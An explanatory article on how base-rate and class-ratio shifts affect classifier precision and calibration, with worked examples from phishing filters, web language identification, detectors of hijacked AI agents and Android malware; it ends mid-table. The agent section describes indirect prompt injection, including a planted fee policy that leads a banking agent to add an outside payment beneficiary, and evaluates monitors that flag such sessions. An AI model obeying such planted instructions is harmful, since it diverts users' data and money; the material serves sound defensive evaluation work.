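# Base-rate and class-balance shifts between training and deployment of models

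## What a base rate is and how a change in it affects a classifier

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. The simplest kind has a positive class, which somebody wants to find, and a negative class for everything else. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of positives in a population. Developers often train and test classifiers on data with about as many positives as negatives, because a test set with the real-world base rate might contain only a handful of positives. They then deploy the classifier where positives are rare. For example, one payment in several thousand is fraudulent, or one patient in a hundred has the disease. In security, an attacker decides how many positives arrive, so the base rate can jump within an hour.

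The example throughout is a mail filter that looks for phishing, messages that pose as a bank or an employer to steal passwords. A neural network turns each message into an embedding, a long list of numbers that records the network's internal activations for that message. A final layer turns the embedding into a single score, and the filter flags every message that scores above a fixed threshold. The inputs that score exactly at the threshold form the decision boundary.

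A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter flags, and a false negative is a phishing message that it lets through. The usual measures are recall, or the true-positive rate, which is the share of phishing messages that the filter flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of legitimate messages that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC, a common summary over all thresholds, is the probability that a random phishing message scores higher than a random legitimate one. None of these three measures depends on the proportion of phishing messages, because each is calculated from rates within the classes.

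### Precision

The person who reads the flagged mail cares about what share of the flags are correct. This share is called precision, and it depends heavily on the base rate.

Suppose the filter has a recall of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. Write π for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Out of N messages, πN are phishing and the filter flags πrN of them. The other (1 − π)N are legitimate and the filter flags (1 − π)fN of those. N cancels, which leaves

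precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

On 10,000 messages the same filter, with the same threshold, gives these results:

| Base rate | Phishing flagged | Legitimate flagged | Precision | Flag rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 0.95 | 47.5% | 92.5% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 0.15 | 5.9% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 0.018 | 5.1% | 95.0% |

The filter is the same in every row. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, rises even as the flags become nearly worthless, because most messages are now legitimate and the filter is slightly more accurate on those. A filter that never flagged anything would have 99% accuracy in the middle row. For this reason, Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) warn in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* against comparing accuracy directly across samples with different prevalences. The flag rate is also misleading, because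 it can't fall much below the false-positive rate however rare phishing becomes. An operator who took the 5.1% in the last row as the share of messages that are phishing would overestimate it by a factor of about fifty.

The ratio of true flags to false flags is (r/f) × π/(1 − π). For this filter r/f is 18, so false flags outnumber true ones when the base rate is below 1 in 19, about 5%. At a 1% base rate, perfect recall would raise precision only from 0.15 to 0.17, so any large improvement has to come from a lower false-positive rate. Restoring precision to 0.95 without changing recall would require a false-positive rate of around 0.05%, 99 times smaller than the current one.

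### What a new base rate does to a probability

Many classifiers output a probability, which people tend to read as the chance that a given message is phishing. That reading is right only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 90% of the messages that a calibrated classifier scores at 0.90 are phishing. Calibration holds for a particular population, and Bayes' rule shows what happens to it in a different one.

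The rule is simplest in odds, where a probability p becomes p/(1 − p). For a message x,

odds of phishing given x = [p(x|phishing) / p(x|legitimate)] × π/(1 − π)

The bracketed term is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often a message like x appears in phishing mail than in legitimate mail. It contains the class-conditional distributions p(x|y), where y is the class. The base rate appears only in the last factor, which is the same for every message.

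Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The logarithm of the odds is the logit, so the logit of the probability equals the log likelihood ratio plus the logit of π. If the base rate changes from π to π′ and the class-conditional distributions do not, the first term stays put and every message's logit moves by the same constant:

new logit = old logit + logit(π′) − logit(π)

If a classifier is trained on data that is half phishing and then deployed on mail that is 1% phishing, its logits should all drop by 4.60, because the logit of 0.5 is zero and the logit of 0.01 is −4.60. This is the same as dividing the odds by 99. An output of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1, which become 1 to 11, a probability of 0.083. An output of 0.99 becomes 0.5, and the model has to output about 0.999 before the actual probability of phishing passes 0.9.

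Rescaling the outputs in this way, without retraining, is called prior correction. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, start from case-control studies, where researchers recruit patients and healthy subjects in proportions unrelated to how common the disease is. A classifier trained on such data gives probabilities that do not hold for the real population. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves the correction as a theorem and notes that it is unusual because it lets a model learned from one distribution give valid probabilities on another, whereas nearly all machine-learning research assumes the two are the same. The correction adds the same constant to every message's log-odds, so it changes neither the order of the messages nor the AUROC.

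This correction requires the new base rate, either known or estimated from unlabelled mail, and original probabilities that are right for the original population. Elkan stresses that the theorem concerns true probabilities, which a learning algorithm's outputs may not be. A small error in the original probabilities can become a large one after correction. Suppose an overconfident model outputs 0.99 for messages whose true probability on balanced data is 0.90. Few people would notice the error on the balanced test set, but after correction to a 1% base rate, the output is 0.50 and the true probability is 0.083. According to Elkan, naive Bayes classifiers, which treat the features of an input as independent within each class, are overconfident in this way, though they usually rank examples correctly.

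### Where the threshold should go

Precision alone does not determine whether a filter is worth running. A phishing filter that is right in 15 of every 100 flags may still be worthwhile if a missed message leads to an emptied bank account and a false alarm wastes ten seconds of someone's time. The threshold for flagging a message should reflect how much harm each kind of error does.

Let a false positive cost C_FP and a false negative C_FN, and let correct decisions cost nothing. If a message is phishing with probability p, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP and passing it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper choice whenever

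p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

With equal costs, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/21, or about 0.048, and the filter should flag many messages that are probably harmless. Elkan's example is a large credit-card payment, which a bank can sensibly refuse even when it is most likely legitimate. Elkan also warns that all the costs must be measured from the same baseline. A well-known loan dataset breaks this rule. Its cost table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash position after a refusal is the same in both cases.

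The formula can omit the base rate only if p is the probability in the population where the filter works. If the scores come from a model trained on balanced data, the threshold must include the correction, and the rule is to flag when the model's odds exceed (C_FP/C_FN) × (1 − π)/π. The table gives the resulting thresholds on the uncorrected output.

| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Base rate 50% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
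|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| 20 times | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 100 times | 0.0099 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

At a 1% base rate, leaving the threshold at the customary 0.5 therefore amounts to treating a missed phishing message as 99 times worse than a false alarm, whether or not anyone intended that. This may be about right for some organisations. A higher threshold raises precision but lowers recall, and how much recall is lost for a given gain in precision depends on how well the scores separate the two classes.

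### When the correction is valid

Everything so far depends on the assumption that the class proportions p(y) change while the class-conditional distributions p(x|y) do not. A change of this kind is called label shift, or prior probability shift. In the example, phishing becomes rarer, but typical phishing messages and typical legitimate messages look the same as before.

Label shift is plausible when the class causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms. If twice as many people catch influenza this winter, more patients will have a fever, but the share of influenza patients with a fever should stay about the same. Flores and colleagues adopt this causal structure for clinical work, where an underlying condition produces the observations and its frequency differs between populations. Phishing also fits reasonably well, since the sender's purpose comes before the wording.

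In rain forecasting, by contrast, the inputs cause the outcome. Humidity and air pressure cause rain, and a wet year is wet because it has more humid, low-pressure days. If the readings capture the causes that matter, the chance of rain on a day with given readings stays the same. Here p(y|x) stays fixed and the distribution of the inputs changes, which is called covariate shift. Prior correction would make the predictions worse. Suppose a model trained in a region where it rains on 20% of days is deployed in one where it rains on 40%, and it outputs 0.70 for a particular afternoon. Under covariate shift, 0.70 is still correct, but prior correction would raise it to 0.86 by counting the wetter climate twice, once through the humidity reading and once through the base rate.

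Unlabelled data cannot settle whether label shift or covariate shift has happened. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (Tasche, 2023) shows formally that different joint distributions of inputs and labels can produce the same distribution of inputs. Suppose the phishing filter uses one feature, urgent wording, which occurs in 80% of phishing and 20% of legitimate messages, and was trained on balanced data. In deployment, 26% of messages have urgent wording. The base rate has fallen to 10% if label shift is the right model, but to about 36% if covariate shift is. Both answers fit the observed 26%. As Tasche notes, people usually choose between the models by reasoning about causes. A sample of labelled cases from the new population would be better evidence, if one is available.

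### Training ratio, deployment ratio and mix

Reports that a classifier "failed under imbalance" can refer to any of three changes, which call for different remedies.

The training ratio is the class balance of the data that the model learns from, and developers set it themselves. They might delete nine in ten legitimate messages, or give each phishing message more weight. These choices don't change the deployment base rate, the class-conditional distributions or the likelihood ratio of any message. For an ideal learner with ample data, the only effect is the constant offset in the logits, which prior correction removes. Elkan gives an equivalent rule for resampling instead of moving the threshold. To make a learner with a threshold of 0.5 behave as though its threshold were p*, developers can multiply the number of negatives by p*/(1 − p*). If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm,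 they keep one legitimate message in twenty, sampled so that the different kinds of legitimate message keep their proportions.

Real learners depart from the ideal to different degrees. A Bayesian classifier models each class separately, so by Elkan's analysis a new training ratio changes only its estimate of the base rate. The ratio has little effect on how a decision tree grows but a large effect on pruning, the step that removes unreliable branches. When one class is very rare, a standard pruning method often reduces the whole tree to a single node that labels everything as the common class. Elkan recommends training on the data as it comes and accounting for misclassification costs afterwards, when making decisions. His argument covers Bayesian and tree methods. A deep network could behave differently, because very unequal classes may also alter the embeddings it learns, which adding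 a constant at the output would not correct.

When only the deployment ratio changes, this is label shift on a trained model. The network still gives each message the same embedding and score, so recall, false-positive rate and AUROC stay the same. Precision, flag rate, accuracy, calibration and the best threshold change by amounts that can be calculated from the formulas above.

The mix within a class is the share of each kind of example inside it. Suppose 90% of legitimate mail is ordinary correspondence, of which the filter flags 1%, and 10% is genuine account notices from banks, of which it flags 41%. The notices are hard negatives, which are negative examples that closely resemble the positive class. Together the two kinds give the false-positive rate of 0.05. At a company where notices make up 30% of legitimate mail, the overall false-positive rate rises to 0.13 and precision falls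 from 0.15 to 0.065. At another company, where notices are only 1% of legitimate mail, precision is 0.39. The base rate of 1% and the filter's error rate on each kind of message are the same in all three places.

Attackers change the mix of phishing messages. If one attacker sends 3,000 copies of a single template, the base rate rises sharply and the filter catches either nearly all of the copies or nearly none. The recall of 0.90 was an average over the phishing messages in the test set, so it no longer describes how the filter performs on the phishing messages now arriving.

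| What changes | What stays fixed | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| Training ratio | Deployment base rate; p(x\|y); likelihood ratio of each input | The model: its logit offset and, for some learners, its boundary and embeddings |
| Deployment ratio | Embedding and score of each input; recall; false-positive rate; AUROC | Precision; flag rate; accuracy; calibration; best threshold |
| Mix within a class | Base rate; embedding and score of each input; error rate on each kind of example | Overall recall or false-positive rate; AUROC; precision; calibration |

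When the mix within a class changes, the likelihood ratios change too, so no single constant can correct for it. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* splits each class into unknown subclasses, assumes that only their proportions change, and re-estimates those proportions from unlabelled data. This assumption is label shift applied to subclasses, so it doesn't cover a kind of message that was absent from the training data.

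### Language identification on the web

A classifier used to collect text in rare languages from the web faces both very low base rates and unfamiliar negatives. In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to recognise up to 1,629 languages, with the same amount of text for each. They had good reason to balance the data, because text in its natural proportions would contain orders of magnitude more English than Quechua, and a model trained on it might miss the little Quechua there is.

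They illustrate this with a hypothetical classifier that has 99% precision and 99% recall for some language on a balanced development set, and a false-positive rate of 0.01%. If the web has 100 billion pages and 10,000 are in that language, the classifier finds 9,900 of them. It also flags 0.01% of all other pages, which is 10 million, so only about one in a thousand flagged pages is in the right language. The 99% precision is correct when the language makes up about one part in a hundred of the test data, as it would in a balanced set of roughly a hundred languages, but on the web it makes up one part in ten million.

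The real crawl had better results than the hypothetical one, but they were still poor. Caswell and colleagues ran a 224-language model with a median F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 96.8% over about 100 billion documents, then had speakers of 17 of the languages, or of closely related ones, check samples. The median share of sentences in the right language was 5.5%. Rarity explains only part of this. Half of the sentences labelled as Oromo were English sentences containing the word "essay" at least three times, because a letter sequence in that word is common in Oromo. Other collections filled up with garbled PDFs or broken web code, kinds of negatives that clean training text hardly contains. English was a hard negative for Nigerian Pidgin because it is nearly identical and far more common. Caswell and colleagues recommend reporting the false-positive rate against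 each major language, since an overall rate depends on which other languages are in the test set.

Putting the true base rate into the classifier removes the false positives, but it also makes the classifier miss nearly all of the real documents. Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?*, work through a text that is 100 times likelier under a rare language than under English. If English makes up 40% of all text and the rare language one part in a million, the odds still favour English by 4,000 to 1. Dent and colleagues propose changing the population instead, by searching places where the language is plausible, such as the online groups where learners of Louisiana Creole write to one another. In a forum where one post in a hundred was in the target language, the hypothetical classifier would be back at 99% precision, provided its false-positive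 rate stayed the same on the other posts there.

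## Detecting hijacked AI agents when attacks are rare

Security researchers faced low base rates long before AI agents existed. An intrusion detection system reads a network's logs and raises an alarm when an entry looks like an attack. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson argued that false alarms are the limiting factor for such a system. He imagined a small installation that writes 1,000,000 log records a day and has two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If every ten records count as one event, there are 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, it would raise a hundred false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be real. Recall matters much less, since cutting it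 from 100% to 70% at the stricter false-positive rate lowers the share of real alarms only from 66% to 58%.

Nobody had tested how many false alarms people will tolerate in computer security, so Axelsson had to guess. He drew on studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, and concluded that most people stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false.

*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (Stamp, 2022) describes a detector for commands in which an attacker misuses legitimate Windows programs. In testing, its precision averaged 0.998 and its recall 0.990 across the programs. On a live stream of commands from many client machines, it produced far more false positives than Stamp expected, which he attributed to the base rate. The base rate probably explains most of them, although the live stream may also have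 contained kinds of harmless command that the test data lacked.

### Hijacked agents and the data about them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a mail client or a payment service, and reading what they return. An attacker can plant instructions in that text, for example in an email the agent will open. This is called indirect prompt injection, and an agent that follows the instructions has been hijacked. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, studied detectors that read the record of a finished session and decide whether to send it to an analyst. They first kept each detector and its threshold fixed and changed only the share of attacked sessions.

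Most of the data in *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) comes from a corpus of 12,536 artificial agent sessions generated with a single language model, Llama 3.3 70B. The corpus has 5,536 attacked sessions, 4,000 ordinary ones, 1,500 in which the agent notices the planted instruction and refuses it, and 1,500 hard negatives, which look suspicious but are harmless. In one attacked session, a user asks a banking agent to apply for a loan and check the fees. The fee lookup returns the fees together with a fake policy about sending customer information to an outside address, and the agent adds that address as a payment beneficiary. In one hard negative, an email thread mentions forwarding a document to an audit address and the agent's summary mentions a $5,000 payment, but the audit address belongs to the user's own company and every recipient is a colleague. When Pinjari and Saint-Germain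 had Llama review its own output, it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, mostly because they contained suspicious content.

The second dataset, AgentDojo, consists of recorded runs of five commercial models doing tasks in a simulated office, bank, travel agency and chat workspace. Abbasi and colleagues used 2,294 runs in which the attacker succeeded and 392 with no attack.

They tested several kinds of detector. The simplest is a logistic regression on ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as how many different tools it called. A second regression adds a count of the calls to each tool. A small recurrent network reads the calls in order, and another regression uses the words of the whole session, including the planted text. Another detector follows the design of *DriftNet* (2026), in which a network reads an embedding of each step. The last is AlignmentCheck, a monitor released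 by Meta that needs no training on either dataset. It prompts a language model with the original request and a record of the agent's actions to judge whether the newest step serves a purpose other than the user's.

Real attack rates are unknown, so Abbasi and colleagues calculated results for rates from 1% to 10%. They also audited eleven evaluations of similar detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples in the test sets that contained both classes. None of the eleven evaluations varied that share, and only four reported any measure that covers all thresholds. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed relevant work.

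High shares of attacks like these inflate precision and any score calculated from it. *DriftNet* reports an F1 score of 0.983 on a test set with 45% attacks. If its precision and recall both equal that figure, its false-positive rate is about 1.4%. With the same harmless sessions but a 2% attack rate, its precision would be about 0.59.

### From an AUROC of 0.879 to a precision of 0.076

Abbasi and colleagues set each trained detector's threshold so that it flagged 80% of the attacked sessions in the training data, and did not adjust it afterwards. The AgentDrift test pool has 831 attacked sessions and 825 harmless ones. The regression on behaviour and tool counts has an AUROC of 0.879 on this pool. At its threshold, it flags 641 attacked sessions (recall 0.771) and 158 harmless ones (false-positive rate 0.192), so its precision in this pool is 641/799, or 0.80.

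Now suppose that 2% of sessions are attacked. Out of 1,000 sessions, the detector flags about 15.4 of the 20 attacked ones and about 188 of the 980 harmless ones. Precision is 15.4/203, or 0.076, which means 12.2 false alerts for every real one. At a 0.1% attack rate, precision would be 0.004.

Even at an AUROC of 0.879, an attacked session scores below a random harmless one 12.1% of the time. In an analyst's queue with 980 harmless sessions, an attacked session therefore ranks below about 119 of them on average.

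The other detectors also show this drop, but its size varies. The precisions in the nearly balanced pool follow from the recall and false-positive rates that Abbasi and colleagues report.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision in the test pool | Precision at 2% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on behaviour | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.74 | 0.054 |
| Regression on behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.80 | 0.076 |
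| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.94 | 0.238 |
| Regression on full text | 0.999 | 0.763 | 0 of 825 sessions | 1.00 | at least 0.77 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 0.769 | 0.173 | 0.82 | 0.083 |

The recurrent network's precision is partly due to its recall being lower than its threshold was meant to achieve. The full-text regression made no false positives, but with only 825 harmless sessions, this shows only that its false-positive rate is probably below about 0.4%. That is good enough at a 2% attack rate. At a 0.1% attack rate, a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.4% and the same recall would have a precision of only 0.16, and ruling out such low precision would require a much larger set of harmless sessions.

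### Which harmless sessions the detector meets

The false-positive rate of 0.192 is an average over two quite different groups. The regression on behaviour and tool counts flags 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives, and hard negatives make up 27% of the harmless sessions in the pool:

0.73 × 0.118 + 0.27 × 0.387 = 0.19

Pinjari and Saint-Germain chose that 27% when they built the corpus. With recall and the 2% attack rate held fixed, precision would vary with the mix.

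| Harmless sessions | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 0.118 | 0.117 |
| 27% hard negatives | 0.192 | 0.076 |
| Hard negatives only | 0.387 | 0.039 |

Not knowing the attack rate is a bigger problem for an operator than not knowing how many sessions look suspicious. Changing the mix of negatives can move this detector's precision at most threefold, while lowering the attack rate from 10% to 1% cuts it about eightfold, from 0.31 to 0.039. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that precision depends as much on the mix as on the base rate, which is true for some comparisons. For example, switching from the pool's mix to hard negatives alone lowers precision to 0.039, and so does halving the attack rate from 2% to 1%.

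The difficulty of hard negatives also depends on the detector. Pinjari and Saint-Germain's baseline is a regression on six surface features, including whether the agent sent anything to recipients outside the user's organisation. It flags 11.6% of hard negatives and 10.5% of ordinary sessions, so changing the ratio of the two would hardly affect its precision. However, it flags 18.7% of sessions in which the agent refused an injection.

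Both groups of researchers count a refused attack as a negative, because the agent did nothing wrong. But a security team might want to be alerted to one, since it shows that somebody is planting instructions in the company's mail. If the team counts such alerts as correct, both the base rate and the precision go up with no change to the detector.

### Average precision at a chosen base rate

Precision at one threshold depends on how someone chose the threshold. Average precision avoids this by summarising the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall over all thresholds, but its value depends on the base rate of the test set. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, proposed recalculating such measures at a fixed reference base rate, so that results from periods or groups with different class proportions can be compared. Abbasi and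 colleagues use this version of average precision, which they call prevalence-weighted. The calculation for a base rate π has four steps:

1. Sort all the test sessions by score, from highest to lowest, and treat each score as a possible threshold.
2. At each threshold, measure recall and the false-positive rate in the test pool as it stands.
3. Put those two rates and π into the precision formula.
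4. Multiply each precision by the recall gained since the previous threshold, and add up the results.

Suppose a detector ranks two attacked and ten harmless sessions from most to least suspicious in this order: harmless, attacked, harmless, attacked, then the other eight harmless ones. Recall rises only at the thresholds set at the two attacked sessions, by 0.5 each time. At the first threshold, recall is 0.5 and the false-positive rate is 0.1. At the second, they are 1 and 0.2. If π is 50%, precision is 0.83 at both thresholds, so average precision is 0.83. If π is 2%, precision is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.098) at the first and 0.02/(0.02 + 0.196) at the second. Both equal 0.093, so average precision is 0.093. The AUROC is 0.85 in either case.

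For the regression on behaviour and tool counts, this measure is 0.523 at a 10% attack rate, 0.232 at 2% and 0.156 at 1%. Random scores would give a value close to the attack rate, so 0.232 at a 2% rate is about ten times better than chance, even though it looks poor beside an AUROC of 0.879.

Reweighting the test data to a 2% attack rate keeps every session and in effect counts each harmless one about 49 times. Discarding attacked sessions until they make up 2% of the pool would leave only 17 of the 831 alongside the 825 harmless ones. A recall of 0.77 measured on 17 sessions has a standard error of about 0.10, compared with 0.015 on all 831, and depends heavily on which 17 remain. An earlier version of the study discarded attacked sessions, and its interval for this detector at 2% was 2.46 times as wide as the reweighted one.

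The gain would be larger if recall were the only source of error, but both methods use the same 825 harmless sessions, and at a low base rate a few high-scoring ones strongly affect the result. The reweighted interval still runs from 0.183 to 0.330. Collecting more harmless sessions would narrow it further, though a pool with 831 attacked sessions would need about 40,700 harmless ones to bring the share of attacks down to 2% without weighting. Like prior correction, reweighting is valid only under label shift.

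### AUROC or the precision-recall curve

Researchers disagree about which summary to use when positives are rare. AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that ROC plots can mislead readers on imbalanced data, because people misread specificity, the share of negatives that a classifier correctly passes. The regression in the worked example produces 188 false alerts, even though its specificity of 0.81 sounds decent.

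*The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* defends the ROC curve on the grounds that class proportions do not affect it. A random classifier always has an AUROC of 0.5, but its average precision changes with the base rate, so a reader can't tell whether an average precision of 0.2 is good without knowing the base rate.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, object to the common advice that the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is the better measure for comparing models when one class is rare. They rewrite both areas as averages over thresholds t placed at the scores of the positives:

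AUROC = 1 − average of FPR(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of [FPR(t) / flag rate(t)]

FPR is the false-positive rate. Apart from the constant (1 − π), AUPRC differs from AUROC only in the division by the flag rate. The flag rate is small at high thresholds, so AUPRC penalises a false positive near the top of the ranking much more than one further down, while AUROC penalises both equally.

In the twelve sessions above, swapping the first two puts an attacked session at the top, and swapping the third and fourth moves the other attacked session up one place. Either correction raises the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.90. At a 2% base rate, the first raises average precision from 0.093 to 0.55, and the second only to 0.13. McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally for swaps of neighbouring positives and negatives. They conclude that the choice of metric should depend on which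 mistakes matter in use, not on rarity alone. They recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and people will act only on the top of the list, as when chemists pick a few molecules for costly trials, and AUROC when missed cases are the main worry or nobody knows yet how the model will be used.

They also raise a fairness problem. When two groups have very different base rates, the correction that raises AUPRC most tends to be in the group with more positives. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, selecting for AUPRC improved the ranking in the 5% group and, in one version, worsened it in the 1% group. The proof assumes a model that is perfectly calibrated for the low-rate group, and the evidence was mixed on real datasets with smaller differences in base rate. Their literature search found 424 papers that repeat the usual advice, 167 of them without citing a source.

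Which hijacking detector looks better depends on the measure. At 2% attacks, the regression on behaviour has a higher average precision than the AlignmentCheck monitor with Llama, 0.152 to 0.089. The monitor has a slightly higher AUROC, 0.856 to 0.830, though the intervals overlap. At the thresholds in the table, where both catch a little under 80% of attacks, the monitor also has higher precision, 0.083 to 0.054. The regression apparently has fewer false alarms among its highest-scored sessions, which would suit an analyst with time for only a few sessions a day, while the monitor would suit a team that has to find most of the attacks.

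This supports McDermott and colleagues on choosing between models, but it does not make AUROC a good description of what an analyst will see. Saito and Rehmsmeier criticize AUROC as a description, and McDermott and colleagues accept that high ROC figures can communicate performance badly. Abbasi and colleagues report the areas under both the ROC and precision-recall curves, along with precision at a fixed threshold. This seems sensible, because only precision at a fixed threshold measures what share of a team's alerts will be real.

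### Results on a second benchmark

All the calculations so far assume that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same in the new population. Abbasi and colleagues tested this assumption by applying the AgentDrift-trained detectors to the AgentDojo runs, and it did not hold. Every trained detector had an AUROC between 0.473 and 0.520, which is indistinguishable from chance. The regression on behaviour and tool counts flagged 22.5% of the hijacked runs and 22.4% of the harmless ones. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.02, the same as picking sessions at random.

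Detectors can learn the task from AgentDojo. When Abbasi and colleagues trained the same kinds of detector on part of AgentDojo and tested them on other user tasks, AUROC ranged from 0.741 to 0.996. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, their attacks, the models that produced the sessions and the definition of a successful attack, so the experiment cannot show which difference caused the failure. Whatever the cause, the class-conditional distributions have changed, and prior correction cannot help a detector that ranks sessions no better than chance.

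AlignmentCheck did much better. With Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930. Its released decision rule, which flags a session if any single step looks wrong, flagged 90.0% of the hijacked runs and 17.3% of the harmless ones. In the AgentDojo pool, where 85% of the runs are hijacked, its precision is about 0.97. At a 2% attack rate, precision falls to 0.096.

When one flagged step is enough to flag a whole session, the chance of a false positive grows with each step. On AgentDrift, the same rule flags 22.1% of harmless sessions, which average between five and six steps. If errors on different steps were independent, a false-positive rate of about 4.5% per step would produce that result.

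With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the underlying model, the rule flagged only 3.8% of the harmless AgentDojo runs (about 15 of 392), and its precision at a 2% attack rate rose to 0.320 (interval 0.203 to 0.591). On AgentDrift, the same monitor flagged 31.3% of harmless sessions, and its precision was 0.054. Before making any monitor calls, Abbasi and colleagues had recorded a prediction that precision would stay clearly below 0.5 on both benchmarks. The Llama results supported this prediction, but the interval for Claude on AgentDojo is too wide to confirm it. Meta had evaluated the monitor's prompt on AgentDojo, so the monitor's results there may be somewhat optimistic.

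### What artificial sessions leave uncertain

The full-text regression's near-perfect scores probably reflect how the sessions were made more than they reflect hijacking. In AgentDrift, the token "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary training sessions, 5% of attacked ones and none of the hard negatives. Removing all digits barely changes the AUROC, because many other words also indicate the category. Pinjari and Saint-Germain report that 29% of the planted instructions include an address at the same invented domain, and that 75% of the hard negatives mention $5,000. AgentDojo has a similar weakness. Five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones, so a rule that looks for them has an AUROC of 0.998.

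Pinjari and Saint-Germain also found that a session's category can often be guessed from the invented people and companies in it. Predicting the category by looking up a test session's cast in the training data gave 86% accuracy, compared with 56% for always guessing the larger class. Abbasi and colleagues re-split the data so that no cast appeared in both the training and test sets, and found no detectable drop in performance for any of their detectors. This leak does not seem to explain their results, but it could matter for a detector that relies more heavily on names.

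The harmless sessions are the larger worry when predicting precision, because they make up 49 of every 50 sessions at a 2% attack rate, and here one language model wrote them from 250 task templates. A real company's agents would handle odd requests and abandoned tasks that no template covers, and the false-positive rate on those could be higher or lower than 0.192. Neither benchmark contains sessions from a working organisation, so the 2% attack rate and the 27% share of hard negatives are still assumptions.

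## Android malware detectors trained and tested at different class ratios

The studies of hijacked agents kept each detector fixed and varied only the share of attacks in the test data. To measure the effect of the class ratio in training, researchers have to retrain a detector at several ratios and test each version at several ratios. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) did this for Android malware in *TESSERACT*. They suspected that unrealistic class ratios and careless handling of dates had inflated the F1 scores of published detectors, which were as high as 0.99.

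### Apps, detectors and the share of malware

Pendlebury and colleagues took 129,728 apps dated 2014 to 2016 from AndroZoo, a public archive of apps from Google Play and other markets. They labeled the apps with VirusTotal, which runs a file through many antivirus engines. They counted an app as harmless if no engine flagged it and as malware if at least four did. They left out the apps that one to three engines flagged, about 13% of the archive. This makes the labels more reliable but removes borderline apps, which a deployed detector would have to judge and would probably misclassify more often.

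They tested three detectors. Drebin is a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes with a flat boundary. Its inputs are yes/no features, such as whether an app requests a given permission. MaMaDroid summarises which functions in an app call which others, and passes the summary to a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The third detector is a neural network that uses Drebin's features.

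The share of malware among Android apps is uncertain. A large company privately told Pendlebury and colleagues that it was about 6%, a measurement study called AndRadar found about 8%, and Google's 2017 security report suggested 6% to 10%. In AndroZoo itself it was 18.8%. Pendlebury and colleagues used 10%, and let it vary between 8% and 12% from month to month. The AndroZoo figure counts each distinct app once, but a scanner on people's phones encounters an app as often as people install it, so its base rate could be quite different.

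They then set three conditions for a fair experiment:

1. Every training app is older than every test app.
2. Within each test period, the malware and the harmless apps come from the same dates.
3. The share of malware in the test data is close to the share in the wild.

Breaking the first condition lets a detector train on malware that did not yet exist when it is supposed to be working. Breaking the second lets it tell the classes apart by the age of their apps, for example because only newer apps use a recent Android function. The third condition applies only to the test data, so developers are free to choose the training ratio.

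### Why more malware in training moves the boundary

An SVM is trained by choosing a boundary that keeps the total penalty low, where each training app adds a penalty if it is on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. Where the two classes overlap, any boundary puts some apps on the wrong side. If developers delete most of the harmless training apps, the boundary moves into the harmless region, because the move now adds fewer penalties for harmless apps and still removes just as many for malware.

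Pendlebury and colleagues illustrate this with a linear SVM on two features. A simplified version can be worked out exactly. Suppose harmless apps are normally distributed around the point (0, 0) and malware around (2, 2), with a variance of 2 in each feature. If a share φ of the training data is malware, the line that makes the fewest training errors is

x₁ + x₂ = 2 + ln((1 − φ)/φ)

and the detector flags everything above it. The table tests three such lines on data with 10% malware.

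| Malware in training | Boundary | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | x₁ + x₂ = 4.20 | 0.46 | 0.018 | 0.74 |
| 50% | x₁ + x₂ = 2.00 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
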